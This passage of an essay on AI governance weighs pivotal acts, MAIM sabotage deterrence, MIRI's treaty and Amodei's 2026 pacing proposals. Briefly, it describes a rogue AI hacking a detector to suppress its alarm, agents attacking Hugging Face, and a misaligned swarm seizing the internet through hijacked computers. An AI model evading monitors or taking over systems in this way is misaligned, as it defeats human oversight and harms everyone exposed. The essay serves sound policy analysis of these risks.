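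Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He also asked whether the plan included killing political leaders who opposed it, and what would keep a world dictatorship friendly to its citizens. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are frightening. He argued that other proposals sound gentler because they are vague, and that nobody can tell whether Critch's is less frightening until Critch makes it more specific.

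Critch had asked readers to take for granted that the immune system would work, so he had no answer ready. Other readers found more problems. One noted that the pulse devices would amount to missiles, and asked what would happen if the system were in the United States and the rogue AI in China or Russia. There would also be false alarms. If the system checked 10,000 data centres every day with a one-in-a-million chance of error each time, it would wrongly disable three or four a year.

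The same reader argued that people can already build machines that are practically impossible to hack, by giving them fixed code, spare hardware and very few inputs. Someone else replied that a detector of rogue AIs can't be that simple, because it has to process huge amounts of data and needs frequent updates. A rogue AI that hacked the detector could suppress the alarm until it was safe from the devices.

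Yudkowsky is right that the example depends on coercion, but so does every law. The amount of force matters less than who controls it and whether anyone can stop them. If ten states each run the devices on their own territory, one state's mistake does limited damage, and no single state can use the network to rule the others. Countries that refuse to join are a problem, because a rogue AI can run there if the others leave them alone. But if the others force them to join, Critch's process starts to look like what Yudkowsky described.

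### If one project gets far ahead

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy thinks the critics of pivotal acts have a point about hostility and mistrust. But she notes that they tend to assume slow change and several leading developers, so their alternatives may not suit a world where one project suddenly pulls far ahead. She asks what such a project should do if it can align its AI but can't get other countries to join it.

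She answers that it should behave so that nobody predictably regrets having supported it or left it alone. It would obey international law, with narrow exceptions. It could, for example, sabotage a laboratory that was about to kill millions of people, but only if it could neither persuade the laboratory nor get the authorities to act in time. It would also compensate economies it disrupted and would not normally supply weapons that upset the balance of power.

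This would frighten people less than burning all GPUs, but it needs a better-aligned AI, because the AI has to find plans that keep all these promises instead of doing one narrow job. Rivals would also have to believe the promises, even though a developer that meant to break them would make the same ones.

A reader asked how anyone could know beforehand that they lived in a world with a single leader. Kosoy replied that the project needs to be sure only that its AI is aligned, and she hoped that a detailed mathematical theory, tested by experiment, could show this. The reader was more worried about plans that help slightly in such a world and do great damage in any other. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one project will pull far ahead. If it does, a plan lowers the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, and if it doesn't, the plan raises the risk by four. Overall, the plan raises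 the risk by 1.2 points. The developer's estimate of how suddenly AI will improve can therefore determine whether the plan seems worth carrying out, and researchers disagree widely about how sudden the improvement will be.

### Why states might strike first

Governments can sabotage a rival's AI project as well as race it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of the data company Scale AI, expect that any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance would lead its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals have a reason to stop it whether or not the state keeps control of its AI, because losing control would endanger everybody and keeping it would let the state threaten their survival. The developer therefore can't reassure them by proving that its AGI is aligned, and Beijing could be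 more frightened of an AGI that reliably does what Washington wants than of one that doesn't.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could range from covert interference to a physical attack. They think MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let others see some of what happens inside them.

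The precedents for preventive attacks are less conclusive than they sound. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both countries developed nuclear weapons, so leaders may consider preventive action more often than they take it.

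A pivotal act is about as clear a bid for dominance as there could be, so a developer has to include the chance of sabotage by rivals in its estimate of whether the act would work. In the earlier example with a 20% background risk, a developer could accept a deployment risk of up to 13% for an act with an 80% chance of working. If rivals have an even chance of stopping the act once it has begun, its chance of working falls to 40% and the acceptable deployment risk falls to 7%. If the struggle also leaves the world in more danger, no deployment risk is acceptable, as in the earlier case of an act that backfires.

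Critics doubt that sabotage would keep the peace. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, deterrence needs clear red lines that others can monitor, and rivals who are able and willing to act when somebody crosses one. Security at the leading projects would also have to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for foreign governments to watch and interfere with the projects. *Against racing to AGI* raises the possibility that projects become very hard to hack or otherwise sabotage. Only the threat of missile strikes would then remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

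Another problem with comparing AI to nuclear weapons is that early-warning systems can detect a missile launch, but a software breakthrough may leave no sign outside the building. A state might therefore attack too late, or attack a project that was no threat. If deterrence works despite these problems, it lowers the background risk, leaving less for a pivotal act to prevent.

### The international halt that MIRI wants

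Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and check how their owners use them. The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI. The drafters think these measures would be enough with current technology, but they concede that advances in AI could weaken them and that governments don't yet have the political will.

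Only a few countries have to agree at first. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%, so the American and Chinese governments could control about 90% of it.

A country outside the treaty could still become able to build superintelligence. Suppose it has a tenth of the computing power it needs, and better algorithms halve the requirement every year. It would have enough after about 3.3 years without buying another chip. The treaty therefore has to restrict research as well as hardware, although a few researchers with a new idea are much harder to find than a data centre.

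An agreed halt would also have to be backed by force. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, so his challenge to Critch about coercion applies to his own proposal too. Unlike a pivotal act, a halt would have public rules, so states would know beforehand what could bring an attack, and nobody would have to rely on an AGI to enforce it.

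### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies made a more modest request in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked Washington for a way to slow AI. It had 1,134 signatories, including Dario Amodei, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By mid-August it had 1,376, at least a quarter of them anonymous (Deseret News, 2026).

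The letter's signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They expected companies to automate AI research soon and feared that capabilities would then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Newspapers described the letter as a call to slow down, but as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it was a request to prepare for coordination, not to change pace immediately.

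According to The Decoder, they also argued in the letter that they were asking a government because every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials.

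The letter shows that many people at rival companies want to be able to slow down together. But signing it requires little of them, and it doesn't specify when anyone would use the tools or who would decide.

### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei (2026) went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities. One of his reasons was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The other was that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. He worried that within six to twelve months, such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

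He proposed three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that others can check whether it keeps its promises.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

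He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He would have rejected the idea in 2023, because nobody could have learned much about aligning powerful agents from the models of that time. Training would continue, so this is a much smaller step than the halt MIRI proposes.

The reactions of Amodei's rivals are some evidence against the claim that they would never cooperate. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed that the pace should slow. Altman promised to let in evaluators as well. Amodei had asked for exemptions from competition law, which may forbid rivals to agree on how fast to develop their products, but Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting. Still, agreeing with an essay does not commit a company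 to act, and each company could take only the first step alone.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Amodei, called for everybody to slow down. That timing is a good reason to have somebody else set the pace, but a weak reason not to slow down. Amodei seems to accept at least part of this argument, since his second essay, from November, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without restraint), and measures to pace the frontier.

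Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that it would bind a company that wanted to evade it. For example, a developer can write a risk report that meets the legal requirements but contains little information, and it isn't clear who would reject it. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone relevant joined it. Amodei has called a pause infeasible and undesirable, so it is hard to tell how strongly he would still oppose one if China agreed to stop.

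### What governments have done so far

Donald Trump opposed slowing down, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). China's public reaction was hostile too. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, saw the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

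The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and doesn't want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, thinks it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has called the country a "grave danger". Falcucci would rather emphasise what both sides stand to lose, as negotiators did in the Cold War talks on limiting nuclear weapons.

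The two governments have nevertheless agreed on smaller things. In November 2024, they agreed that they should not delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence advocated measures similar to Amodei's first step. None of this limits the speed of AI development, but a hotline could help prevent a war if one country's AI got out of control, and officials who use it would get practice in sharing bad news with a rival.

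### What happens if somebody cheats

The joint proposals differ most in how soon they could start and what they can do to a party that breaks the rules.

| Proposal | Speed | Enforcement | Coercion | If one party cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing tools, as the letter asks | Work can start now | None yet | None | There are no limits to break yet |
| Voluntary pacing by companies | Weeks | Evaluators and bad publicity | Very little | Careful companies lose ground and may speed up again |
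| Laws in democracies | Months or years | Regulators and courts | Ordinary legal penalties | Courts can punish companies at home but not abroad |
| Agreed limits between the US and China | Probably years, unless a crisis hurries them | Each side inspects the other | Sanctions or withdrawal from the deal | The honest side loses some or all of its lead |
| International halt | Probably years, unless a crisis hurries it | Chip tracking, inspections and research bans | Up to military force, even against non-members | Members must find and stop the project before it succeeds |

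Amodei's plan has a problem between its second and third steps. He hopes to gain a year or two, but he thinks American models lead Chinese ones by at most six to twelve months. If only the democracies slow down, a one-year delay could use up the whole lead. So they need either China's agreement or export controls that slow China too, and pressing for the controls may make the agreement harder to get.

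Rivals can make a workable pact without trusting each other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that such a pact needs shared warning signs and brakes that the parties can enforce. Each side must be confident enough that the other is also restrained, and inspections can provide that confidence even between enemies.

The longer a secret project takes, the more likely inspectors are to catch it. Suppose they have a 10% chance of discovering it each month. A project that needs 18 months to build a dangerous system then has a 15% chance of escaping notice, while one that needs six months has a 53% chance. If a halt begins early, a cheater still needs a long time to build a dangerous system. Pacing lets everyone keep moving towards such a system, so the time a cheater needs keeps shrinking and inspections have to improve to compensate.

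Delay therefore has a downside, but these routes can affect a developer's decision even if they are unlikely to succeed. In the example with a limit of 13%, suppose holding back leaves a 30% chance of an agreement that would halve the 20% background risk. The background risk is then 17%, and the highest deployment risk the developer could justify falls from 13% to about 10%.
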